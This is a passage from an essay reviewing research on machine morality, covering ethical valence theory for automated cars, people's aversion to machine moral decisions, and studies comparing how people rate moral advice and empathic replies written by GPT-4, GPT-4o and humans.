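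In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) look for a way to make a car behave well without claiming that it reasons morally. They hold that computers don't understand what their symbols mean, so a machine cannot deliberate about dignity or justice. But they think designers still have moral work to do. They imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no opinions about age or sex, yet people would rightly call the result discrimination, and its designers should have built in limits to prevent it.

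Evans and colleagues apply the same idea to cars. In normal driving, a car can keep everyone safe, but when a crash is unavoidable, one person's safety may conflict with another's. Their "ethical valence theory" treats each person as having a claim on how the car behaves, and the software balances these claims by rules that people have chosen. One rule might always put the safety of child pedestrians before that of passengers.

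The paper's title overstates what this argument shows. Putting children before passengers is a moral ranking, just as Welsh's tiers are, and the car applies it without asking anyone. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such machines behave "as if they were moral agents", but they deny that the car does any moral thinking. Someone who watched their car and one of Welsh's design avoid the same child would see no difference, and in both cases people would have chosen the ranking in advance.

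How a robot is described may still affect whom people blame, as Véliz fears. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as fully responsible agents even when they plainly are not.

### How people respond to a decider that does not feel

People may refuse a machine's decisions however well it is designed. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies. In the first six, people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they saw machines as unable to think fully or to feel. In two of these six studies, people objected even when the machine's decisions turned out well.

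The last three studies tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, or by making it seem more capable of feeling or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but none reliably removed it. Summarising his research in *The Morality of Mechanical Minds*, Bigman says that people want those who make moral decisions to be able to feel as well as think. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) relates such reactions to an older finding in psychology that people tend to protect those who seem warm but not very competent, such as babies, and to fear those who seem competent but cold, such as killer robots.

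The results are very different when people read what a machine has written. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of the Moral Turing Test. They showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was right or wrong. A person had written one explanation in each pair and the language model GPT-4 had written the other, but the readers did not know this. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When told that a computer had written one of each pair, the readers identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass as human, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

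The human authors in that study were not experts. In 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. They asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. On average, people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

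Gray worked on both this study and the earlier one with Bigman, and the two are compatible. People can admire a machine's advice, which leaves the decision and the responsibility with someone else, and still not want the machine to decide whether a prisoner goes free.

Advice that people admire is not always sound. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers before asking them about a trolley dilemma. People's judgements shifted towards whichever answer they had read, so the influence did not depend on the answer being right. This happened even when they knew the answer came from a chatbot, and most said they would have made the same judgement without it.

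In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues published four experiments in which 556 participants read about someone's good or bad experience and compared replies. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies from people, including trained crisis-line workers. They still rated the AI replies higher when the researchers labelled which replies came from AI.

Another set of studies from 2025, by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, shows that labelling a reply as human or AI does matter. The nine studies had 6,282 participants. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. The label made the most difference to replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People who wanted emotional support generally chose to hear from a human.

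The two findings are compatible if labelling a reply as machine-written lowers its rating, but not always by enough to cancel the advantage of its wording. Ovsyannikova's participants were also judging replies to somebody else, and a person who is upset may care more than they did about whether anyone is actually sorry.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability. Many people accept apps that track their location, but that does not make the tracking right. Ratings are good evidence of acceptance, which matters to anyone planning to put a robot in a care home, but they don't reliably indicate whether a moral judgement is sound, because readers may reward confidence, length or a pleasant tone. To test that, researchers would have to check the machine's reasons, for instance by seeing whether it gives the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. Even a robot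 that writes excellent advice about consent might handle a frightened resident roughly. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, advises researchers to say whether they are assessing a system's reasoning, its behaviour in a real setting or the human oversight around it.

Ratings also cannot show that sympathy is real. In Rubin's studies, people rated the same kind of machine-written reply as more or less empathic depending on who they believed had sent it, and some of those beliefs were false. Sparrow, who thinks moral words get their authority from the life of the person who says them, could take this as evidence that people care about more than the words. But it shows only what people want from a reply. A machine that felt something would have received the same low rating once its reply was labelled as machine-written.
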